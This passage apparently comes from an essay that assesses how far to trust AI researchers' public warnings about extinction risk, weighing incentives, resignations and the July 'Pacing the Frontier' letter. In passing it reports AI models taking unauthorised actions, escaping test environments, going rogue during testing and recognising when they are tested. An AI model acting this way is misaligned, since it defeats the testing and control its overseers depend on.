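| Today's models are safe | Reassures customers and regulators | Looks foolish or dishonest after an accident |
| Future models could kill everyone | Advertises power, attracts investors and worried researchers | Invites limits or a ban |
| We don't know how to control such models | Attracts researchers who want to solve the problem | Makes it look reckless to keep building |
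| Our rivals would be less careful | Justifies staying in the race | Very little |
| Governments should be able to slow everyone down | Lets the company slow down without losing its place | Could limit its growth |

Hubinger more or less made the first three claims. GDN Online reported that he called the risk from existing models "low" and said he was worried about what might come after them. Together, those two claims would suit any company that sells a product now and promises a more impressive one later, but his admission that Anthropic lacks a plan doesn't fit that pattern. The company responded to the warnings more conventionally, stressing that its models had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", according to TechCentral.ie's *So, we’re back to ‘AI killing us all’*.

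Samuel Marks, who runs an oversight research team at Anthropic, also responded to Coxon, writing that AI developers carry on despite the danger partly for commercial reasons and partly because they believe they are racing against less responsible companies. Employees of every AI company have a reason to believe their competitors are less responsible, and they can't all be right. The belief would also justify staying in the race at almost any level of danger. A listener should probably discount the argument about less responsible competitors more heavily than the 10 percent.

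If warnings of extinction help AI companies, as the criti-hype charge holds, then an Anthropic researcher who calls those warnings nonsense is speaking against their employer's interest. Industry critics who make the charge should therefore find that researcher unusually credible.

### The employee's own interests

A public claim that helps an AI company doesn't necessarily help the employee who makes it. In *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, Nolan (2026) reported that Anthropic's valuation might approach $2 trillion when it listed. If a post about extinction raised the value of a $2 trillion company by 0.01 percent, shareholders together would gain $200 million, but an employee with $5 million of shares would gain only $500. Even if criti-hype works, the share price gives an individual researcher very little reason to take part in it.

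Jobs and friendships are likely to matter more. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October, which the company says had nothing to do with safety concerns, probably discouraged their former colleagues from speaking freely. At Anthropic, warning about extinction seems less risky, and it might take more nerve to say that the danger is exaggerated. *I Agree With Jacob*, a blog post by paddo (2026), quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him". Hubinger and Marks were therefore expressing a view fairly close to their boss's, which makes their warnings weaker evidence than the same warnings from people whose managers dismissed the subject.

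Safety researchers also need to make sense of their own careers. If AI posed no danger, their work would be unimportant, and if disaster were nearly certain, it would be hard to justify helping an AI company. Marks wrote that he works at Anthropic because he hopes to make extinction less likely. People in his position may therefore drift toward intermediate estimates, which justify both having a safety team and staying at the company. This is speculation, but such a bias would lower very high estimates, unlike the bias the critics describe.

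### Sincerity, access and accuracy

The September statements are good evidence that some of Anthropic's staff are frightened. Fortune (2026) reported that Joe Benton, a third safety researcher there, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Axios reporters had talked for months with dozens of people inside Anthropic and OpenAI, and found them "increasingly spooked". Coxon also wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words to sound sensible in the press but express fear in private. Cain's advisers exaggerated what they privately believed, whereas AI executives understate their fears if Coxon is right, which is hard to reconcile with deliberate hype. But this is one man's report of conversations that nobody else can check.

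Hubinger's job puts him in an excellent position to know whether Anthropic has a plan for controlling superintelligence, so what he wrote about that was probably the most informative part of his post. His access is less relevant to extinction, because there he was predicting what would happen once AI systems began to improve themselves. He considers existing models a low risk, so he can't have been describing something he had already seen in one of them.

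Cal Newport, a computer scientist and writer, disputes that prediction. He says that nobody knows how to build superintelligent machines, that making today's language models larger won't be nearly enough, and that the companies avoid the problem by claiming their models will work out the rest. The main question is therefore whether AI can take over AI research, and employees can see some of the relevant evidence every day. In June, Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude was writing more than 80 percent of its code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Writing code isn't the same as having research ideas, but people inside the company can judge better than Newport how far one has led to the other, though not whether a superintelligence would kill anyone.

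Employees with access to unreleased models can also correct the impression that companies give outsiders. Gioino reported that Alan Chan, the research fellow who said AI companies often hadn't deployed safeguards internally, added that published safety tests may not reflect how the companies use their models. Employees would know about such a gap long before the public did.

Nobody can yet say whether the 10 percent estimate is accurate. Hubinger didn't explain how AI would kill everyone, so readers can't examine the steps. Axios called the warnings "impossible to validate or appraise".

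The best available comparison is with people in the wider field. Nolan cites a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts. The typical respondent gave a 5 percent chance that AI advances would cause extinction or something similarly severe, and 10 percent when the question mentioned losing control of advanced AI. So Hubinger's figure isn't peculiar to Anthropic, but it is more alarming than the survey's because his covers a single decade and the survey set no deadline. The agreement is better evidence that his view is normal in the field than that it is true, since the researchers surveyed had no way to check their guesses either.

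### The July letter

In late July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research. Stan (2026) explains in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that they wanted the means to slow down later and weren't asking anyone to do so yet. The letter had 1,134 signers on the first day, and the programmer Simon Willison later put the number at 1,324.

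It would be difficult to get more than a thousand people to lie for their employers, so most of the signers presumably meant what they signed. But signing carried little risk for them. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division signed, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the wording. The signatures would have been far stronger evidence of alarm if a thousand employees had defied their managers to sign.

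Some signers still seem to have expected trouble. A copy of the first day's list, saved in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), shows that 267 of the 1,134 people on it withheld their names, so those 267 can't have been looking for personal publicity.

The list is weaker as evidence of inside knowledge. It includes senior researchers, but also recruiters, sales staff and a network engineer, who may know no more about unreleased models than a well-informed outsider. Of the signers, 533 were from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Google and Meta are much larger companies, so a much greater share of Anthropic's staff signed than of theirs. People at Anthropic may know something that the others don't, but it is at least as likely that more of them were already worried when they joined.

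The letter also doesn't support Hubinger's number. Its text, which appears in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, opens by saying that AI could make the future dramatically better but that this isn't guaranteed. Someone who put the chance of extinction at 1 percent, or who worried mainly about jobs, could agree with that and still want governments to have a way to slow AI development. Some signers went much further in their comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the coming acceleration to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote that survival depended on slowing the race.

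The signers also had a reason unrelated to AI's dangers to support the letter's proposal. They acknowledged that competition prevents any company from slowing down alone. If every company had to slow down, researchers who want more time to test a model or a less frantic job would benefit, as would a company afraid of losing its lead.

### Who joins and what colleagues share

Selection can make a rare worry look common. If one AI researcher in ten considers extinction a serious possibility, and these researchers are nine times as likely as the others to join a safety team, half of the team will take the possibility seriously.

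Some researchers were worried about AI risk before they joined an AI company, which also counts against the idea that companies buy their employees' opinions. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith spent years investigating AI risk at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, before he moved to Anthropic in November 2025, for reasons he gives in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025). His Anthropic salary can't have caused concerns he already had. Listeners have less reason to suspect that employment biased researchers like him, but they also shouldn't assume that a team of such researchers came to agree through their work at the company.

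Marks wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". This could be because people worry more as they learn more, or because the people who joined earlier were already more worried. Many senior people joined when AI companies were small and most applicants would have had a strong interest in the danger. Amodei has questioned whether newer employees are joining Anthropic for the right reasons, according to a source who spoke to Axios. If later recruits came for the money, senior staff would be more worried than junior staff even if nobody had changed their mind since being hired. Senior staff also tend to own more shares, so a supporter of the criti-hype theory would have predicted the same pattern.

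Marks gave no figures, and he can only have spoken to some of the people he was describing. An anonymous survey could distinguish the explanations if it recorded when people joined, what they thought then and which models they had worked with since. If people with access to the newest models had grown more worried than colleagues who joined at the same time but lacked that access, that would suggest they had learned something alarming.

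People can also leave because they are worried, as Coxon did. When a company loses its most worried researchers, those who remain are less worried on average, even if none of them has become more optimistic. The average opinion inside a company therefore depends on who joins and leaves as well as on what its models can do.

Shared beliefs extend beyond any one company. Ough reports that the researcher Parker Thayer traced the accounts that first spread Coxon's post and found that many belonged to people who already thought AI was very dangerous. Thayer linked them to funding networks that included Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, both investors in Anthropic. He took this as a sign of a well-funded publicity campaign, but the pattern would look much the same if people who agree about AI read each other's posts and gave money to the same causes. Either way, their support for Coxon adds little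 independent evidence.

### What companies let their staff publish

Employees publicly say only what they feel able to say. In 2025, WIRED reported that OpenAI had become more "guarded" about publishing research suggesting that AI could be bad for the economy, and that at least two members of its economic research team had left, according to Landymore's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth*. OpenAI denied suppressing research. A spokesperson said the company had expanded its economic work since hiring its first chief economist, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. Both accounts could be accurate, because a company can fund more research while becoming more selective about what it releases.

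If the reports are right, they fit one version of the criti-hype theory rather well. A company that cared only about its image might tolerate predictions of extinction, which make AI sound powerful, and hold back a careful paper about lost jobs, which would mostly annoy customers and politicians. However, the staff who openly expressed fear in September worked for Anthropic and the economists worked for OpenAI, so nobody has shown that any single company applies this double standard.

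The economic papers OpenAI did release could all be sound and still give a misleading picture, as with the published trials of psychiatric drugs. Outsiders don't know how many papers its economists wrote.

Companies can influence what staff say without forbidding anything. Carlsmith said he had shown his post about joining Anthropic to the communications staff of both his old and new employers before publishing it, although he was speaking only for himself. This disclosure helps readers allow for the possibility that he softened a sentence. Most employees' posts don't mention whether anyone checked them. Marks's note that he was writing "in a personal capacity" tells readers that Anthropic didn't necessarily agree with him, but his job and colleagues could still have influenced what he wrote.

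Contracts can also limit what researchers say publicly. In 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic complained in an open letter that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns to anyone except the companies responsible, The Hill reported. Six of them signed anonymously. Such agreements can still affect what people write years later. In *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*, Vendrov (2026) describes his junior job at the company in 2022 and 2023, and says he favoured emotional moments partly because sharing them didn't go against the spirit of his agreements. A memoir written with that emphasis will tell readers more about the mood in the office than about the models.

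### Academics with company money

Many university researchers, who might seem a natural alternative to employees, have also received money from the industry. Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla examined the computer science faculty of MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto. Of the 149 professors whose funding they could establish, 77 (52 percent) had at some point received a grant or award from a large technology company. The share rose to 84 percent when they also counted jobs, internships and support during graduate study.

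The headline result was that 58 percent of professors who had published on the ethics of AI had received company money directly, but this was only 19 of 33 people. By the Abdallas' figures, 48 of the 83 AI professors whose funding they could trace had also received company money, which is again 58 percent, so they found no sign that companies had singled out ethicists. They also couldn't trace the funding of 118 professors, and if none of those had received company money, the overall share would fall from 52 to 29 percent.

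Abdalla and Abdalla compare technology companies with the tobacco industry, and the title of their paper alludes to an industry scheme called Project Whitecoat. A research council set up by cigarette makers boasted in 1986 that it had spent more than $130 million on independent research, which had produced nearly 2,600 papers. Most of the money went to work unrelated to the health effects of smoking, and a tobacco company later showed a jury the list of universities that had received it. Abdalla and Abdalla don't claim that technology companies have the same intentions. They concede that litigation exposed the tobacco firms' motives, and that nothing comparable exists for technology companies. They also note that Google once cast doubt on critical research because a rival, Oracle, had funded the group behind it.

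Their data end in the spring of 2020, before Anthropic was founded or ChatGPT was released, so they are best read as history. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, a more recent and more careful study, covered 295 papers. Of the 227 whose authors declared no competing interests, 42 percent had industry ties recent enough for the journals' rules to cover, so such a declaration was only weak evidence of independence.

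The researchers also found that about a third of the editors who decided what to publish had ties to social media companies, compared with a fifth of authors. Of the papers handled by the editors with ties, 11 percent came from their own recent co-authors, while editors without industry ties handled no such papers. When the researchers checked public records against the CVs that some editors had posted, the records showed only 14 percent of the years in which a company had funded an editor. If the records are as incomplete for authors, the share of papers with ties could be well above the half that public records showed, although the same few academics probably account for many of the missing years.

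Papers with industry ties received roughly twice as much attention as papers without them, counting citations, news stories and policy documents. The companies may have promoted the papers, or the researchers may have had better data or already been better known. Whatever the reason, journalists and officials are more likely to hear about research by people with industry ties than about other research.

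Nobody has done the same for academics who make public claims about AI risk. The social media study suggests that many have undeclared ties, but it doesn't show how those ties would influence their claims. A social media company presumably prefers research that finds its platform harmless, but if the critics of AI companies are right, an AI company might be glad to fund a professor who expects AI to wipe out humanity.

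### How far the advice experiments apply

In the experiments on coin jars, houses and lotteries, one person advised another about something with a known value, and the adviser's interest was secret until someone disclosed it. AI researchers' employers are usually public. Most readers already know that Hubinger works at Anthropic, so those experiments provide little evidence about the effect of adding "works at Anthropic" to his name. They may be more relevant to disclosing facts that readers don't know, such as how many shares he owns, when he can sell them, or whether the communications department read his post first.

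Coxon's audience also differs from the estimator with a single adviser. His thread had 169 million views within a week, by paddo's count, and the people who saw such posts included investors, legislators, colleagues and job applicants. A researcher on X has some readers who believe every word and others who assume it is all marketing, and can't give a single figure that allows for both. That could make strategic exaggeration harder, or it could tempt researchers to write for whichever audience they care about most.

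The direction of the bias may be the most important difference. The estimators who heard that their adviser gained from a high price knew to adjust downward, even if they didn't adjust enough. People who hear that a researcher works for an AI company don't agree on whether to adjust up or down. Some will discount a warning that deserves extra weight and others will do the opposite, so average trust could stay the same while most individuals misjudged the warning. Anyone who repeats the experiments with AI claims should therefore ask participants which way they think the speaker leans, as well as how much they trust the speaker.

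Feedback is also slow. Estimators in Cain's experiment had only two rounds of real house prices to learn from, but that is more than the public will get from a forecast of extinction.

Moore and colleagues found that agents favoured their own side, even in private and on flat pay. This finding probably transfers best to AI employees, because it doesn't depend on disclosure or on a secret commission. AI employees also work for one side of a rivalry and hear its arguments every day. But the closest parallel to the agents' valuations is an employee's judgement of whether their own company is more careful than the others. It isn't obvious which estimate of extinction risk would count as favouring Anthropic's side.

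### Does warning the public license a company to keep building?

According to paddo, Amodei agreed with Coxon and then published a plan to keep building. This raises the suspicion that warning people makes it easier to carry on, which would be moral licensing on the scale of a company. Executives who have warned the public about a danger may feel that they have done their duty and that the decision now belongs to governments.

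Nobody appears to have tested this hypothesis. The licensing experiments involved individuals making small choices, whereas a company's decision to train a new model involves many people and billions of dollars. Marks's explanation, that companies continue because of money and competition, accounts for the same behaviour without licensing. Nolan reported that OpenAI and Anthropic have also both paused training while they investigated incidents in which their models took unauthorised actions. These pauses don't refute the hypothesis, because they were responses to accidents and both companies were reportedly working on more powerful models at the time.

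An experiment could at least show whether licensing occurs. Volunteers could run imaginary companies that compete to launch a risky product, and be randomly assigned to publish either a warning or something neutral before deciding whether to launch. Random assignment would matter because people who choose to warn may be more cautious to begin with. If those who published a warning launched more often, licensing would be a reasonable explanation. A second group of volunteers could then judge the companies. In the 2011 study of disclosure, participants thought misleading advice less unethical when a disclosure came first, so the second group might also blame a company less for an accident it had predicted.

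## Researchers who leave AI companies

Listeners can always suspect that a warning from an AI company's employee serves the company. Researchers who resign before speaking, sometimes at great expense, give listeners less reason for that suspicion. But they usually still have some of the interests they had as employees, and going public can give them new ones.

### What leaving changes

A researcher who resigns stops receiving a salary and new grants of shares, but normally keeps shares that have already vested. Those shares can be hard to sell if the company isn't listed on a stock exchange, so someone who left OpenAI two years ago may have as much money tied to its valuation as a current employee.

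Confidentiality agreements and friendships with former colleagues usually outlast the job, and resentment over a lost argument with a manager may too. A former employee may also hope to sell a book, raise money for a nonprofit or join a rival company, and public attention helps with all of these.

Researchers' inside knowledge of a company goes out of date after they leave. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research underlies modern AI, left Google in May 2023. He may still be an excellent judge of how AI works, but whatever he saw of Google's unreleased models is now more than three years old.

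### Leaving as a costly signal

A resignation can be a costly signal, an act that shows sincerity because an insincere person would find it too expensive. Whether it is one depends on three amounts. Let V be what the researcher gives up by leaving, g what they gain from going public, and m the value they place on no longer taking part in work they think is dangerous. An insincere researcher doesn't believe the warning, so for them m is zero, and they leave only if g is greater than V. A sincere one leaves if g + m is greater than V. Leaving therefore separates the two only when

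g < V < g + m

Suppose V is $2 million, g is $0.5 million and m is $3 million. An insincere researcher would lose $1.5 million by leaving, so they stay. A sincere researcher would gain $1.5 million, counting the relief of no longer taking part, so they leave. In this example, anyone who leaves must therefore be sincere. The table changes one amount at a time, and all the figures are fictional.

| Situation | V | g | m if sincere | Insincere researcher | Sincere researcher |
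|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares not yet vested | $2m | $0.5m | $3m | Stays | Leaves |
| Shares already vested | $0.2m | $0.5m | $3m | Leaves | Leaves |
| Large gain from going public | $2m | $4m | $3m | Leaves | Leaves |
| Very large unvested grant | $10m | $0.5m | $3m | Stays | Stays |

Once a researcher's shares have vested, leaving means giving up only some salary, so even an insincere researcher profits from a public exit. The same is true if g, the gain the researcher expects from leaving, is large enough. *'Gambling with our lives'* (Huamani, 2026) notes that Anthropic's founders quit OpenAI to start the company in 2021. By this autumn, it was heading for a valuation of close to $2 trillion. The founders couldn't have counted on that when they left, but a listener in 2021 still couldn't have taken their departure alone as proof that safety was the motive.

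A senior researcher with $10 million of unvested shares has a strong financial reason to stay, so one who stays may be as worried about AI risks as a junior researcher who quits.

V is also smaller than it looks if another company pays just as well. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team for controlling superintelligence, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He joined Anthropic the same month. His move is good evidence that he preferred Anthropic to OpenAI, but it doesn't show that he wanted companies to stop building powerful AI.

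Another weakness of the model is that people may also want to leave for reasons unrelated to danger, such as exhaustion or a manager they can't stand. Someone who was going to quit anyway loses nothing extra by blaming AI risk, and a listener who knows only that they gave up $2 million can't tell them from someone who left because of the risk.

Even a perfect signal of sincerity should have a limited effect on what a listener believes about the danger. In the worked example, the speaker who gains from warnings issued one with probability 0.9 if the danger was real and 0.6 if it wasn't. Those are also the averages for a speaker who is equally likely to be a cynic, who always warns, or the neutral speaker, who warns with probability 0.8 if the danger is real and 0.2 if it isn't. A warning from such a speaker raises a 10 percent belief in the danger to 14 percent. Proof that the speaker isn't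 a cynic would raise it to 31 percent. Giving up another $2 million after that would add nothing, because the remaining doubt is about whether the speaker is mistaken.

A warning that requires a sacrifice might justify more than 31 percent if people make sacrifices only when the evidence is strong. The sacrifice would then deter poorly founded warnings, as in the case of the speaker who loses by warning, whose warning justified 53 percent. But some people have a high m because of their temperament or a long-held conviction. Among them, the sacrifice deters the less committed, who may be just as well informed as the others.

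### What Jacob Coxon claimed

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had worked on pretraining for about three years, mostly at OpenAI. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. In a post on X, he wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

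According to Nolan, Coxon said OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were trying to beat their rivals because they believed none would be as responsible. He also told the Wall Street Journal that events could slip beyond effective human control by the end of 2027, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Resigns, Warning Labs Are Racing Toward Uncontrollable AI*. Unusually, the forecast has a date, but he said only that this could happen, so the forecast won't be wrong if it doesn't.

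Coxon told Axios the day after his post that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. This seems to contradict the charge that neither company was acting responsibly, unless he thinks that taking part in the race is itself irresponsible, which he probably does. He said, "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners", but that is a prediction about how competition will affect Anthropic. Readers who took him for a whistleblower reporting negligence there misunderstood him.

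Several journalists complained that Coxon's warning lacked details. *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Ian Krietzberg of Puck News, who says that Coxon was "not revealing non-public information" about the companies' practices, and the technology journalist Taylor Lorenz, who accuses him of "vagueposting". Forlini herself wants emails, screenshots or a named project that regulators could stop. But she acknowledges that a warning without details may make it easier for other researchers to speak up, since they won't feel they have to prove a case first.

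Confidentiality duties could explain some of the vagueness, and so could the lack of a particular event to describe. In an interview that appears in The Bhutanese's *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*, Coxon told TIME that no single breakthrough had prompted him to leave. He had concluded that things were speeding up and weren't under control. As evidence, he cited AI's recent successes in mathematics and the Hugging Face break-in, both already public knowledge. The closest he came to an observation from inside was telling Axios that models know when people are testing them, which he called "just a daily fact of working with these AIs".

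As an insider, Coxon could speak with most authority about what his colleagues believed. He said he had discussed his decision with many of them and found broad agreement that the industry's course carried significant risks. Three safety researchers who stayed at Anthropic then largely backed his account in public. Listeners therefore have good reason to accept that many people who build AI fear it. This does not show that the fear is justified, and Coxon's argument on that point was one that outsiders could have made.

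### What he gave up and what he kept

Coxon told Axios that he had worked at Anthropic for four months, although *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (Goertzel, 2026) notes reports of as little as six weeks. No shares vested until an employee had stayed six months, so he left with none, about two months early and shortly before a stock market listing that could have made shares easy to sell. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation", he said.

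Axios didn't report the size of Coxon's grant, so outsiders can't calculate V. His timing is still informative, because someone who wanted only attention could have waited until November, collected the first shares and posted the same text. Coxon gave up those shares to leave sooner. An opportunist might also have hurried if public interest seemed likely to fade, and interest was high that summer because AI models had just escaped from their test environments. On balance, though, his giving up the shares makes a cynical explanation less plausible.

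Coxon kept his shares in OpenAI, which was preparing to go public at a reported target valuation of more than $1 trillion. Forlini writes that giving up his Anthropic shares protects Coxon from the criticism that he stands to make millions from Anthropic's listing. That is true, but he could still profit from his OpenAI shares if talk of extinction raises the value of AI companies generally, as proponents of the criti-hype theory claim. He would lose money if governments slowed the industry down, as he wanted.

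His comments about OpenAI also count in his favour. He told TIME that it had many more people than Anthropic who were there "just for money" or hadn't thought about the stakes, and that its internal discussions were more guarded. He still owned shares in OpenAI and none in Anthropic, yet he was harsher about OpenAI, which would be odd if he were trying to protect his investment.

It is harder to decide what Coxon expected to gain. Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* notes that he gave the Wall Street Journal an exclusive before he posted, and that he had a Wikipedia article by the next day. He told Wired that he might become an independent commentator or work for an auditing agency, and Gizmodo says he surely had more options than a week earlier.

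Coxon couldn't have known how widely his post would spread. When Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic in February with the warning that "the world is in peril", his announcement got about 1 million views in 48 hours. Leike's announcement got 6.1 million. Coxon's post got more than 100 million within days, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*. A researcher who had studied the earlier cases would have predicted only some interviews and perhaps a job offer.

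Coxon gave up his shares for what he believed in September 2026, so his sacrifice also doesn't make everything he says from now on trustworthy. If he makes his living as a commentator on AI danger, he will keep benefiting from public attention and will have no more Anthropic shares to lose. His claims in 2028 will deserve the same scrutiny as any other commentator's.

### Did the job change his mind?

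TIME noted that many of the best-known researchers who have left AI companies with public warnings worked on safety, whereas Coxon helped make the models more capable. This would ordinarily make his alarm more informative than theirs, because pretraining doesn't attract worried people the way safety work does.

Goertzel, an AI developer who rejects this kind of fear, argues that Coxon was worried before he ever worked on a leading AI model. He reports that Coxon was a fellow at Newspeak House, a London "college of political technology", in 2021 and received a scholarship in 2022 from a foundation that supports effective altruism, a movement in which many people regard AI as a threat to humanity's future. He takes the scholarship claim from a think tank's reading of the foundation's filings and concedes that the exact sum is "online gossip". Goertzel concludes that Coxon joined the companies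 to change them from within and timed his exit for effect.

If Goertzel has the history right, it supports Coxon's sincerity. Someone who has worried about AI since 2021 isn't inventing the worry to become famous, and Goertzel himself says it "seems heartfelt". But if Coxon was already frightened when he arrived, his resignation is weaker evidence about what happens inside AI companies. Listeners have assumed that something he saw at work frightened him.

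Coxon's own account falls somewhere between the two. Asked whether he regretted his work, he said "Definitely", but added that the world had looked very different three years earlier and that it takes time to absorb emotionally that there is "a decent chance the whole thing goes wrong". Someone who accepted an argument early and felt its force later might talk this way. Watching the progress may have changed how much weight he gave the danger, even if he already believed in it. Neither he nor Goertzel has published anything that shows his 2021 view of how likely a catastrophe was.

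### How other departures compare

Hinton gave up little by leaving Google. He was 75, and Axios notes that the researchers who left over safety before Coxon, particularly those from Google, had put in years of work and presumably owned their shares by then. By the costly-signal model, his departure proves nothing about his sincerity. But other evidence suggests he was sincere. He had said that he once thought general AI was decades away and had changed his mind, and scientists don't usually gain by announcing that their life's work may be dangerous. He also said that Google had acted very responsibly, so he doesn't seem to have been acting on a grudge. His estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance of catastrophe is as hard to check as anyone else's.

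Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI from 2022 to 2024, probably gave the clearest signal of sincerity. He refused to sign an exit agreement that would have stopped him from criticising the company, and expected this to cost him vested shares that made up most of his family's wealth. He had already left, so he could have kept the money by staying quiet. Exhaustion or a bad manager can explain why someone quits, but not why they would give up so much money to be able to speak freely afterwards. OpenAI later let him keep the shares, but he still deserves credit because he expected to lose them when he refused to sign.

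Kokotajlo now has other interests at stake. He leads the AI Futures Project, which became famous for *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress. The group's reputation, and presumably its funding, would suffer if AI progressed slowly and proved harmless. But the scenario describes events month by month, so readers can see where it goes wrong.

Two researchers left in the same week of February 2026. One of them, Sharma, led Anthropic's safeguards research team, so he knew more than Coxon about the company's safety work. But he didn't explain why he was leaving, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). He wrote only that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". His letter mentioned possibly studying poetry, which suggests that he wasn't seeking a career as a critic of AI. He may well have been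 the least self-interested of all these departing researchers, but readers can learn almost nothing from his letter about which values were compromised, or when.

Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI in a New York Times essay objecting to its plans for advertising and to ChatGPT's potential for manipulating users. Her complaint is the most specific, since anyone can see whether ChatGPT carries advertisements, and researchers can study whether it steers people toward the advertisers. Counting her among the insiders who quit over extinction risk would exaggerate their number, because she wasn't predicting extinction. Entrepreneur describes her exit as part of a single wave, along with those of two co-founders of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, whose reasons it doesn't give.

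David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, explained his departure in The Atlantic in October 2026. *AI Safety Employee Quits, Calls for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (LampLighter, 2026) quotes a news report on the essay. Robinson argued that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", and that this method becomes less acceptable as the consequences of each failure grow. He cited the company's failure to keep its AI from going rogue during testing. He thought AI companies should operate more like nuclear power plants, with layers of redundancy and slow, careful planning.

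Readers can assess that argument without trusting Robinson, because the incident is public and he explains his reasoning. They have to take his word for how OpenAI behaves between launches, but his job put him in a good position to know. He called his former colleagues smart and hard-working and said they "try to make good choices", which makes resentment a less likely motive. He isn't an authority on nuclear engineering, and he said that other people know how to do this.

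| Leaver | Cost of leaving or speaking | Access | Most specific claim | Later interests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton, 2023 | Probably small | Senior researcher at Google | 10 to 20 percent chance of catastrophe | Few, as he was already famous |
| Kokotajlo, 2024 | Expected to lose most of his family's wealth | Governance researcher at OpenAI | A dated scenario, published after he left | Leads a forecasting group |
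| Sharma, 2026 | Not public | Led safeguards research at Anthropic | None | Possibly poetry |
| Hitzig, 2026 | Not public | Researcher at OpenAI | Advertising could lead to manipulation of users | A national audience |
| Coxon, 2026 | Unvested Anthropic shares of unknown value | Pretraining at OpenAI and Anthropic | Loss of control possible by the end of 2027 | Commentary or auditing |
| Robinson, 2026 | Not public | Led transparency work at OpenAI | OpenAI takes too little care between launches | A national audience |

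How much these researchers sacrificed indicates how sincere they were, but it has little to do with the quality of their claims. Kokotajlo risked a great deal and made claims that people can check, but Hitzig's complaint is more useful to a regulator than Coxon's, regardless of what either of them gave up.

### Those who leave quietly and those who stay

The worked example assumed that the listener picked a speaker first and then waited to see whether they would warn. But the public usually first hears of a researcher when they resign in alarm, because the resignation makes the news.

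Suppose an AI company has 5,000 employees, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of publicly resigning in alarm in a given year if there is no danger, and a 1 in 200 chance if there is. The probability of at least one such resignation that year is then 99.3 percent if there is no danger and almost exactly 100 percent if there is. The likelihood ratio of hearing about one alarmed leaver is therefore less than 1.01, so a listener who thought there was a 10 percent chance of danger should barely change that estimate.

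The number of resignations would be far more informative. In this example, the company should expect about five in a year without danger and 25 in a year with it. Lichtenberg counts Coxon's resignation as at least the fifth notable safety-motivated exit or joint statement from the leading AI companies since 2023, but nobody knows how many to expect from a safe industry. The count would also mislead if one resignation prompted others, and Coxon did urge his fellow researchers to think about whether to carry on.

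People who leave contentedly attract less attention. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, moved to Anthropic in August 2024, saying he wanted to focus on alignment and do more hands-on technical work. Fortune (2025) quoted him as saying he was "not leaving due to lack of support for alignment research at OpenAI". Andrej Karpathy, another co-founder, described his exit from OpenAI earlier that year as a personal decision, not a reaction to trouble inside the company, according to IBTimes UK's *Who Is Andrej Karpathy?*. He later joined Anthropic too.

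These statements aren't reliable evidence that a researcher left happy, either. A researcher who wants to work in the industry again has good reason to leave politely, whatever they think. Confidentiality duties can also discourage criticism. A listener who discounts an angry exit because the researcher may want attention should also discount a gracious one, because the researcher may want references.

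Staying is just as ambiguous. Coxon said his colleagues stayed out of fatalism. They accepted that the race was happening and tried to make their own part of it as safe as they could, even if they thought there was a decent chance it would get out of control. By his account, those who left and those who stayed disagreed mainly about whether leaving would help. Researchers with large unvested grants also had a financial reason to find the case for staying convincing.

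Some researchers warn about AI risks while still working at AI companies. The day before Coxon's announcement, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, cautioned that the world was unprepared for a rapid rise in AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). He had far more access than Coxon and made a broadly similar point, and he still had his job and presumably his shares. His warning drew much less attention than Coxon's, although on access alone it deserved more.

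Popularity adds a second selection effect. Lichtenberg draws on the work of Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein, who described an "availability cascade", in which a belief seems more plausible just because people keep hearing it. This can happen with true warnings as easily as with false ones. Lichtenberg concludes that the size of Coxon's audience doesn't make him more credible than Sharma or Hinton, who said similar things to fewer people. He attributes the size of that audience to timing, since public anger about data centres had grown sharply in the preceding months. Coxon also put it down to timing, but pointed to the recent cases of AI models escaping from their test environments.

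The public hears even less about worried researchers who join AI companies. Carlsmith already had concerns when he joined Anthropic, and if he had left with the same concerns, he might have received television coverage. Anyone inferring what well-informed people think from their career moves would have to count those who join as well as those who resign.

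## Whom the public trusts about AI

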